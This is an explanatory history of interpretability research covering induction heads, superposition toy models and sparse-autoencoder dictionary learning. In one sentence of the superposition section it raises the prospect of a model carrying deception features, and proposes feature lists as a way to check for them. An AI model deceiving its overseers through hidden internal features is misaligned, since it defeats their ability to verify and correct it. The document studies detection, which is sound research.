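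Two outside researchers replicated parts of the work, and their comments appear with the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replaced the learned attention of heads in two-layer models with simple rules. Perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss caused by ablating the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact A B … A matches, or to the first token if there was no match, recovered about 65%. Allowing for longer matches recovered another 10%, so the simple description was good but incomplete even in a very small model.

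### Later tests of the claim

Work on how induction heads form has mostly confirmed the mechanism. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and found that only three of those dimensions account for the appearance of an induction head. The time until it appears grows with the square of the context length.

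Ablations in larger models have given more mixed results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on invented token sequences that a model could predict only from context. Removing all induction heads reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters also got much worse but stayed above chance.

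The most serious challenge concerns few-shot learning, which is what many people mean by in-context learning. A prompt might list ten words with their opposites and then give an eleventh word. An induction head that copies literally helps little if the answer does not appear in the prompt. Other researchers had found heads that carry a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Adding this vector to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without examples.

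In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples were useless. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. The top 2% of heads by this score barely overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads, and in seven models the two groups did not overlap.

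At first, removing induction heads seemed to reduce few-shot accuracy. But heads with high induction scores also tend to have fairly high function-vector scores, and vice versa, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while keeping the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still caused a large drop, and the difference between the two grew with model size. In the smallest model, both kinds mattered about equally.

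The result was different on the original measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, removing either type had no more effect than removing random heads. This fits poorly with the 2022 claim, which had its best evidence in small models, but the two studies used mostly different models and different ablation methods.

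The 2022 results already hinted that the two meanings of in-context learning would prove to describe different things. After the abrupt change, every model scored about 0.4, whether it had two layers or 13 billion parameters. Larger models are generally much better at few-shot tasks, so a score that stays the same across sizes can't be measuring that ability. Olsson and colleagues called the result strange and traced it to large models gaining most of their advantage in the first ten tokens. They had chosen the measure because it didn't require selecting particular tasks.

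Induction heads may still help few-shot learning to develop. In the models whose training Yin and Steinhardt could follow, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the more complex one develop. Timing alone would be weak evidence for this, and some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. A better test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form.

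The induction-head mechanism has held up well, as has the claim that it drives in-context learning in small attention-only models. That claim now looks too strong when extended to the few-shot abilities of larger models. Olsson and colleagues had allowed for this possibility by noting that the mechanism might change later in training.

### Use in designing other architectures

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist and AI researcher at Stanford, gives induction heads as an example of interpretability leading to better models. Potts says the discovery of these heads led to improved state space models, and names H3 and BASED. A state space model carries a summary of the text forward from token to token, while attention compares every token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of compute in long texts.

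*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) took two small test tasks from the induction-head work. In one, a model had to recall which token had followed a special marker. Two existing state space designs scored 35.6% and 6.8% on this task, while attention scored 100%. Fu and colleagues concluded that the older designs were bad at remembering what followed an event and at comparing tokens across a text, so they built a layer, H3, to do both. One part of H3 shifts its memory by a position at each step, which keeps the previous token available, and a multiplication then compares tokens. This closely resembles how a previous-token head and an induction head divide the work.

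H3 scored 100% on the marker task. On ordinary web text, its perplexity (e raised to the loss, so lower is better) was 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer and 24.0 for the better of the older designs. A hybrid that kept two attention layers reached 19.6.

But success on the small tasks did not fully carry over to language modeling. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 language models for *Zoology* and found that H3 and similar designs still did worse than attention. On average, 82% of the gap came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair seen earlier in the text, although these made up only 6.4% of all tokens. The earlier tests had required one recall per text, from a small vocabulary, whereas real text requires many recalls at varying distances. *Zoology* therefore introduced a harder test with several queries per text.

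BASED came out of that second round. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, combined a low-compute approximation of attention over the whole text with exact attention over windows of about 64 tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, BASED beat Mamba, a leading state space model, by an average of 6.22 points on three tasks that depend on recall. It also generated text up to 24 times faster than a standard transformer with optimised attention. The transformer was still far better at recall, scoring 73% on one information-extraction task, compared with 24% for BASED and 13% for Mamba. The paper also proves that a recurrent model's memory must grow with the length of the text to solve the harder test exactly.

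Potts is right about H3, but interpretability deserves only part of the credit for BASED. Its immediate motivation was an analysis of prediction errors, which did not require looking inside a network. The recall task is also older than the research on induction heads. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) credits it to Olsson and colleagues, but *Zoology* traces it to work on associative memory in 1969. The 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues gave people a reason to think the task mattered for language models.

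### Where ideas and compute came in

The main idea was a hypothesis that came with a test, the prefix-matching score. Researchers could apply the score to any transformer, and one of the outside replications soon used it to find likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Researchers also needed compute to train the models whose saved snapshots showed that the heads and the bump in the loss curve appear together.

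Most of the necessary compute was available before the result. The circuit is visible in a two-layer model. The larger study needed models with up to 13 billion parameters, which few organisations had in 2022, but Anthropic had trained them for other reasons. The ablations were many small jobs that often ran on spare capacity. According to the paper's statement of contributions, the project began when Chris Olah noticed the bump in a two-layer model and decided to check which tokens' losses had changed.

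More compute alone had not explained why one-layer transformers follow a different scaling trend from deeper ones. Earlier research on scaling laws had found this difference by training models of many sizes, and Olsson and colleagues think the lack of induction heads is a plausible reason for it. More compute did not correct the later overstatement either. Yin and Steinhardt cite ablation studies that had not separated induction heads from function-vector heads, including one on a model with 66 billion parameters, almost ten times the size of their own largest model. Separating the two kinds of head required a better control and a different measure of success.

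An automated search could probably have found induction heads, but perhaps not the explanation. A program that removed each head in turn and measured the loss on late tokens would have flagged them, at least in small models. It would not have shown what they did unless its tests included something like repeated random sequences. That test is simple enough for a broad search to include, and it can be scored without human judgment. Deciding that the result explained in-context learning was harder, and researchers later had to revise that conclusion.

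## The theory of superposition, 2020–2022

The residual-stream framework and the work on induction heads explained much about attention but very little about neurons. Researchers who studied image classifiers could often work out what a neuron detected, but they had already found some neurons that were hard to interpret because they responded to several apparently unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic, after the linguists' term for a word with several meanings.

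### Cats, cars and dogs

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier built at Google, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) checked whether these share some subtle visual property by using feature visualisation, which adjusts an image step by step until it activates the neuron strongly. The resulting images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common property.

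*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the earliest report of polysemantic neurons in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and others. These neurons were a serious obstacle for Olah and colleagues, who wanted to read algorithms from the connections between neurons. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

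Olah and colleagues also found a circuit that suggested why some neurons respond to unrelated things. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car neuron and instead spreads the car signal across a number of neurons that mainly detect parts of dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so the mixing can't be due to a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

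This was a guess based on a few examples, and researchers challenged the interpretation of the best-known ones in late 2026. Two years after *Zoom In*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues presented the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), for which they built networks small enough to show superposition directly. Olah was again a co-author.

### Older sources

Neuroscientists had long distinguished a local code, where each neuron represents one thing, from a distributed code, where a pattern across many neurons does. Elhage and colleagues point out that "distributed" covers two different ideas. To represent sixteen objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours, a local code needs sixteen neurons. A code with one neuron per shape and one per colour needs eight, because it splits each object into independent properties. A binary code, the only one of the three that resembles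 superposition, needs just four neurons, since 2⁴ = 16, but it fails if two objects appear at once.

Another source is the idea that networks combine concepts by adding vectors. In 1990, Paul Smolensky formally defined the representation of "A and B" as the sum of the representations of A and B. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues tested this on a modern image network in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). They added the network's vector for a photograph of a dog to its vector for a photograph of a cat, and the sum resembled its vector for a photograph of both.

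Recovering vectors from their sum is harder than adding them, especially when there are more possible vectors than dimensions. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics developed in the 2000s, shows when recovery is possible. Suppose a list has n numbers, of which only k are not zero. A computer can recover the list from about k log(n/k) suitable weighted sums of its numbers, up to a constant factor. For a list of a million numbers, ten of them nonzero, k log(n/k) is about 115. However, the computer must know the weights and solve an optimisation problem for each list.

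The closest precursor concerned word vectors, which represent each word by a single list of numbers. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what happens to a word such as "tie", which can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. They argued that its vector is approximately a weighted sum:

v_tie ≈ α₁ v_clothing + α₂ v_match + α₃ v_act

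Under a simple model of how text arises, they proved that each weight is the share of the word's uses that have that sense. To test this, they merged random pairs of words into artificial words and compared each artificial word's vector with the predicted sum. For GloVe, a standard type of word vector, the average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction) was 0.91 with 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

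One can't recover the senses of "tie" from its vector alone, because infinitely many sums give the same vector. Arora and colleagues therefore decomposed the vectors of all the words together, looking for a set of directions such that each vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. They found about 2,000 such directions for 300-dimensional vectors and called them atoms of discourse. The clothing sense of "tie" shares an atom with words like "shoe" and "jacket". This procedure is called sparse coding or dictionary learning.

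### The toy model

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues made up data with known features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a shorter vector h with m entries and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

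ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Column i of W, written W_i, is the direction that stores feature i. The entry of WᵀW for features i and j is the dot product W_i · W_j, which measures how much their directions overlap.

Training minimises the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance I_i:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

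The set-up assumes that most features are rare, that features outnumber neurons, and that some features matter more than others. Elhage and colleagues think real data has all three properties. As an example of rarity, most positions in an image don't contain a dog's head, and most words in a text don't refer to Martin Luther King.

One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored only the five most important ones, at right angles to each other. Without the ReLU, it did this at any sparsity. With the ReLU, it stored more than five as the features became sparser. At first it arranged less important features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at high sparsity all the features overlapped with others.

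### Five features in two dimensions

In a small example with five features and two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that the network stored only two features, at right angles, when all five were always active. It stored four in two opposite pairs at 80% sparsity and all five in a pentagon at 90%.

Simple arithmetic shows why a pentagon can work. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so unit vectors along them have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309. Directions two steps apart are separated by 144 degrees and have a dot product of −0.809. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value 1:

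| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WᵀWx | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| After adding a bias of −0.309 | 0.691 | 0 | −1.118 | −1.118 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative overlaps and the bias removes the positive ones, but the bias also reduces the active feature's output from 1 to 0.691. Making the vectors about 1.2 times as long and the bias more negative can correct this, and the trained models did something similar. An input of 1 then gives an output of exactly 1, but an input of 0.5 gives about 0.28, and any input below 0.31 gives 0.

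The next table compares the average squared error of each arrangement when one feature, chosen at random, is 1 and the others are 0. The error is summed over the five features with equal weight.

| Arrangement | Features stored | Error without ReLU | Error with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles | 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Pentagon, no bias | 5 | 1.50 | 0.19 |
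| Pentagon, bias −0.309 | 5 | 2.60 | 0.10 |

Without the ReLU, storing more features increases the error. Shortening the vectors reduces the error for the pairs or the pentagon to 0.60 at best, which is no better than ignoring three features. This agrees with the proof that a linear network never gains from superposition. With the ReLU, the pentagon has the lowest error of the four.

The pentagon fails when two features that are not neighbours are active together. If features 1 and 3 both have value 1, their vectors add up to a vector in the direction of feature 2. With unit vectors and the bias of −0.309, the network outputs 0.309 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for features 1 and 3, which are present. If neighbouring features such as 1 and 2 both have value 1, the network outputs exactly 1 for each.

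Sparsity determines how often such collisions can occur. At 90% sparsity, about 8% of inputs have two or more active features. At 80% sparsity the figure is 26%, which may be why the trained network arranged features in opposite pairs at that level.

The same reasoning applies with any number of features. Elhage and colleagues split the loss according to how many features are active, and when features are very sparse, the terms for zero or one active feature dominate. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the interference it causes costs

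Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)²

This is zero whenever the overlap is negative or the bias cancels it. The network therefore gains from storing an extra feature, and the resulting error comes mainly from positive overlaps and collisions.

### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues tested when a feature is worth storing by giving a network two features but only one dimension to store them in. The network can store only the first, W = [1, 0], only the second, W = [0, 1], or both in opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. They varied the sparsity and the second feature's importance, trained ten networks for each combination, and found sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. Each arrangement's loss changes smoothly, but the arrangement with the lowest loss switches abruptly where two of the loss curves cross.

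*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short algebraic argument for when superposition reduces error. Two features share one dimension, and each is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Storing one feature and reporting zero for the other gives an expected squared error of p. Storing both in opposite directions fails only when both are active, which happens with probability p². Both are then wrong, so the expected squared error is 2p², which is lower than p whenever p is below one half.

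*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a related model in which a feature can receive a fraction of a dimension. Shi and colleagues explain that sharing dimensions is worthwhile in this model only if the features have a kurtosis above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a quantity divided by the square of its average square. A feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability p, and otherwise zero, has kurtosis 1/p, so sharing is worthwhile only if such features are active less than a third of the time.

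Larger toy models produced geometric shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, this fraction clustered at a few values: 3/4 for features arranged in a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons on a sphere arrange themselves to be as far apart as possible.

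The shapes are probably the least general part of the paper, though they attracted a lot of attention. Elhage and colleagues call them "too elegant to be true" in some ways and suspect that they are partly an artefact of the toy model. The model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* tends to form one large block of overlapping features, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes. Features that often occur together can form clusters or rings.

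### Polysemantic neurons in the toy models

The coordinates of the vector h in these experiments have no special meaning, so h, like the residual stream, has no neurons in the usual sense. Adding a ReLU to h makes its individual coordinates matter, as in an MLP block. With 10 features and 5 neurons, each neuron stored one feature when the features were dense and several when they were sparse. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons in a network stored one feature and others stored several.

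In a further experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute value of each input. Doing this exactly takes two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so forty neurons can handle twenty features. A forty-neuron network trained on 100 sparse features computed approximate absolute values for more than twenty, using neurons that each served several features. They concluded that a network can compute with features in superposition as well as store them, and suggested that a real network may act as a noisy version of a much larger one.

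Many neurons in this experiment had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron would seem to respond to a single feature when its activation was strong and to a mix of features when it was weaker. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, where a neuron often makes sense only on the examples that activate it most. This is probably the paper's best link to real networks, although Elhage and colleagues call it only suggestive.

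### What the theory changed

If superposition is common, the right units of analysis are directions, not individual neurons, and there are more directions than neurons. This would explain why Elhage and several of the same colleagues had made so little progress with MLP neurons in 2021. It would also mean that studying each neuron more carefully is not enough to solve the problem.

The theory also suggested what to do about it. Elhage and colleagues described three options:

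- **Train a network without superposition.** A penalty on activity in the hidden layer removed it from the toy models but raised the loss, and the cost could be much greater in a real model.
- **Find the directions afterwards.** If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, dictionary learning might recover the set. Researchers soon tried this with sparse autoencoders.
- **Combine the two**, by training a network with somewhat less superposition so that its directions are easier to find.

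Safety was part of the motive for studying superposition. Someone who could list every feature in a model could in principle check that no deception features feed into certain circuits. This is much more ambitious than explaining a few behaviours, and it requires the theory to hold throughout the network.

Even a complete list of features might not make circuits readable, because overlapping directions also create connections between unrelated features. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote that they had come to see these spurious connections as a central issue for understanding a model's circuits in general, beyond single examples.

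### Objections to the theory

The toy models show that superposition can happen when the data consists of sparse, separate features. The models can't show that real data is like that, because Elhage and colleagues built this assumption into the inputs. They acknowledged that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition because they can have other causes. If two features are stored along the axes of two neurons, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues also describe polysemantic neurons in networks with enough room to give every feature its own dimension. Random starting weights can put two features on one neuron, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can keep them there.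 In language models, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that a neuron may seem to respond to unrelated concepts when the inputs merely share a word. A neuron may also look polysemantic because the researcher doesn't know the concept it tracks, as a neuron that tracked entropy would to someone who had never studied thermodynamics.

To demonstrate superposition, researchers would have to recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions. How many they can recover depends on how they read the layer. With one dimension and the two features above, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly when they are rare, but the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained. In general, the number of dimensions a single linear map needs grows almost as the square of the number of simultaneously active features, while the number needed by the optimisation methods of compressed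 sensing grows roughly in proportion. A network's next layer can't run such an optimisation for every input, so a decoder that uses these methods could find features that the network can't use.

A deeper objection is that "feature" is hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and preferred to call a feature a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition is slightly circular, as they admitted, and it assumes that the world divides into such properties at some natural level of detail, which is far from obvious. "Dog" and "greyhound" could be two features or one. Three colours and three shapes could be six features or nine combinations, and a method that looks for more and more directions may just list the combinations.

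The weak feature hypothesis is that networks represent many properties as directions, and a lot of evidence supports it. The strong hypothesis is that everything a network computes with is a direction, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. A complete list of features would explain a network only if the strong hypothesis were true.

There are good reasons to doubt it. A network might use a direction as a counter in some internal procedure, and nobody could interpret that direction without understanding the procedure. Some knowledge may not be stored as a feature at all. When a chess program picks a move by searching many moves ahead, no single internal variable needs to hold the reasons for the choice. Shi and colleagues also cite language models that represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions. In his essay, Sutton warns more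 generally that the contents of minds are too complex for the simple descriptions people look for.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a prediction about a transformer that researchers had trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A small nonlinear network could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but linear readouts failed, which suggested that the model did not store the board as directions. Olah predicted that it did, but with different features, and Neel Nanda then found them. The model records whether each piece belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it is black or white, and a linear readout can recover this. Changing the activations along these directions also changed which moves the model predicted to be legal.

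Olah's prediction could have failed, so its success is some evidence for the weak hypothesis, though only from one small model. The episode also shows how hard the strong hypothesis is to refute, because when a linear readout fails, a defender can always propose that the researchers chose the wrong features.

### Old mathematics and small networks

A lack of compute clearly did not delay the theory. The networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions have about 12,000 weights, compared with about 2.4 million in the attention heads alone of a one-layer transformer from 2021. Some experiments trained a thousand tiny networks and kept the best, but even that took very little compute by modern standards. Elhage and colleagues released a notebook that reproduces some of the main results, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI, along with several individuals, independently replicated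 parts of the work. The field did need large-scale training to encounter the problem. Clean neurons were common enough in some image classifiers that polysemantic ones looked like exceptions, but in large language models the clean ones seemed rare.

It's less clear whether more compute would have made the older method work. Olah and colleagues relied mostly on human labour, and they mention thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. Language models had grown without their neurons becoming easier to interpret, which suggests that size alone would not have helped. A possible reason is that, in the toy models, doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features stored, so a larger network had just as much superposition as long as useful features remained to be stored.

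An automated search might have found dictionary learning without the theory. Klindt and colleagues list work going back to 2012 that applied sparse coding to word vectors to make them easier to interpret. In a 2015 study, people had to spot the odd word out in a group chosen using one dimension of the vectors. They were right 57% of the time with the original dimensions and 71% with the sparse ones. A program that tried standard decompositions on a language model's activations and scored them with a test like this could well have arrived at dictionary learning, though it would have needed human judges or a model good enough to replace them.

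The theory would have been harder to find by search, because there is no obvious way to score explanations of why neurons are confusing. Its ingredients were old, and Elhage and colleagues cite work by Arora and colleagues as the earliest mention of superposition in artificial networks that they knew of. Elhage and colleagues contributed by connecting the mathematics to polysemantic neurons and finding a case simple enough to check. This gave other researchers a reason to use compute for dictionary learning.

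## The move to dictionary learning, 2022–2023

By the end of 2023, dictionary learning, or sparse coding, had become the main method of mechanistic interpretability. The technique was then 27 years old, and researchers had tried it on a transformer in 2021. Few others did the same until the theory of superposition gave them a reason to.

### Sparse coding before superposition

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field wanted to explain why cells in the first visual area of the mammalian brain respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They treated each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of basic patterns. A computer learned the patterns by minimising the squared error of the sum plus a penalty for using many patterns at once. From ten photographs of natural scenery, it learned 192 patterns, most of them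 short edges like those the brain cells respond to.

One of the penalties Olshausen and Field tried in that paper was the sum of absolute values, which the sparse autoencoders of 2023 also used. They also tested the procedure on artificial images built from known patterns, and it recovered the patterns. A year later, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examined the case where there are more patterns than input dimensions, which superposition would later make important.

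Language researchers later used similar methods on word vectors. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Murphy and others in which sparse vectors raised people's precision on an interpretability test from 46% to 92%. By 2017, another group had applied a sparse autoencoder to word vectors.

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), including Olshausen, then applied sparse coding to BERT in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. They argued that skip connections make each layer's vector a sum of the changes made so far, a fact central to the residual-stream framework published nine months later. They therefore learned a single dictionary for all 12 layers, which took about two days on one consumer graphics card.

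Many of the directions were easy to interpret. One picked out "left" as a verb meaning "departed". A simple classifier using only the strength of that direction in layer 4 separated the verb from other uses of "left" with an F1 score of 0.965, about the same as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech (0.963). Another direction responded to passages that repeat themselves, and Klindt and colleagues suggest it may be related to induction heads.

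Yun and colleagues presented the method as a visualisation tool. They tested it by changing the text and measuring how the directions responded. They had little evidence that BERT used the directions, because they did not test whether changing them affected its predictions.

### Attempts to train cleaner neurons

Anthropic's researchers first tried to avoid the problem by training models whose neurons would be easier to interpret. In June 2022, three months before the toy models of superposition, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed a new activation function in *Softmax Linear Units*. The function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax weight:

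SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

This favours vectors concentrated on one neuron. With four neurons, the input (4, 0, 0, 0) gives about 3.8 on the first neuron and zero on the rest. The input (2, 2, 2, 2) has the same length but gives only 0.5 on each neuron, so the output has length 1, down from 4. A model that spreads a feature over several neurons therefore loses most of the signal.

In blinded tests, SoLU significantly increased the share of neurons that people could understand at a quick look, with little or no loss of performance. But Elhage and colleagues also found signs that the model was "hiding" other features, which became even harder to interpret. In a passage quoted in *Interpretability isn't free*, they said they suspected that many features not aligned with any neuron were essential to the model's performance. A method that makes some features harder to interpret is of little use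 to someone who wants a complete account of the model.

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic then went further and trained models in which only one neuron was active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain why with a small example. Four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each have their own correct next token, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts the next token correctly for A and has to guess among three tokens for the rest, so its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Training on squared error would favour neither arrangement,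 since both have an average error of 0.5.

These results persuaded Bricken and colleagues to give up on redesigning the model and to decompose the activations of an ordinary one instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x from the model under study and computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

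x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The vector f has one entry per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each column of W_d is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of f is how much of that direction to add. The second line is therefore the sum that dictionary learning requires, written as a matrix product.

The bias b_d is a fixed vector, roughly a typical activation, so the features describe departures from it. The bias b_e sets a threshold for each feature. As in the pentagon example from the toy models, a negative bias followed by a ReLU removes small responses caused by overlap with other directions.

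Training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

The first term penalises lost information. It isn't enough to select meaningful directions, because a large dictionary can reproduce x almost perfectly with meaningless ones. The second term penalises using many features at once. Suppose x − b_d has length 2. If the dictionary contains its exact direction, the penalty is 2λ. If the autoencoder has to combine two perpendicular directions, each 45 degrees away, it needs 1.41 of each, and the penalty is 2.83λ. The columns of W_d have a fixed length of one because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the entries of f.

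The penalty also makes SAEs of this kind systematically underestimate how strongly features are active. With λ = 1, an autoencoder that should output 2 for a single feature minimizes its loss by outputting 1.5. The squared error is then 0.25 and the penalty 1.5, for a total of 1.75, compared with a total of 2 if it output the correct value.

The dictionary is larger than the layer because, according to the theory of superposition, the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A dictionary of the same size would have to omit or merge some features. Older methods such as principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions that account for most of the variation in the data, can't return more directions than the data has dimensions.

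Finding f for a given x is the difficult part of dictionary learning. Yun and colleagues ran an optimisation of up to 1,000 steps for each batch of vectors, while an SAE does one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods and found that these overfitted. They preferred the SAE because it could handle very large datasets and is only about as powerful as a model's own MLP block, which makes it less likely to find features that the model can't use.

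### From toy data to small language models

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, published *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, which reported the first SAE results prompted by the theory. They generated artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. For each true feature, they found the most similar direction in the trained dictionary, and they averaged these similarities.

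The SAE recovered almost all the features, which slightly surprised the researchers. They had thought it might find directions that kept the loss low but were mostly unrelated to the true features. It worked for dictionaries from one to eight times the size of the true set, and for values of λ spanning nearly a factor of ten.

The same method gave unclear results on a six-layer language model. The measurements that had identified a good dictionary on toy data looked quite different, and dictionaries of different sizes contained different features. The Conjecture team estimated, from weak evidence, that a model with vectors of 256 numbers might hold over 100,000 features. If that was right, extracting the features of a large model could take more compute than training it.

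Sharkey later regretted publishing this number because many readers gave it too much weight. He also strongly suspected that the autoencoders had not trained long enough. In early 2023, the same three researchers tried a tiny model with vectors of 16 numbers. The results, described in *Minor sparse coding update*, looked much more like those on toy data.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues made the method work on real models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). They trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two open models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Sharkey supervised the project.

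The researchers had thousands of features, too many to read by hand, so they used a scoring method that OpenAI had published a few months earlier. GPT-4 is given text that activates a feature and writes a description of the feature. A second model uses only that description to predict how active the feature will be on other text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In the early layers, SAE features scored far higher than single dimensions, random directions or principal components. This advantage shrank in deeper layers and had nearly disappeared by the last layer of the smaller model.

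Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's output. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives someone a snack, the model should predict "Bob" as the recipient. They changed that answer to another name by editing features, which took fewer and smaller edits than editing principal components.

The reconstructions still lost a lot of information. Replacing the residual stream in layer 2 of the smaller model with the SAE's reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40. MLP blocks gave mixed results, because many features never became active on any text. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score.

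### *Towards Monosemanticity*

Anthropic's paper followed a few weeks later, in October 2023, and focused on the MLP block. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 100 billion tokens. They then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features most closely.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made Arabic text harder for the model to predict. No neuron does anything similar, and the one most closely correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes another feature, for the word "God", which makes the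 model more likely to continue with "bless", "forbid", "damn" or "-zilla".

Those examples were chosen because they are clear, so the ratings of randomly chosen features are better evidence. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Each received a score out of 14, based on Jermyn's confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the effect on predictions. Jermyn scored weak activations as well as strong ones, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning if one sees only the examples that activate them most. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning Jermyn couldn't even guess what the typical neuron did. The difference is large, but it comes from a single rater who worked on the project.

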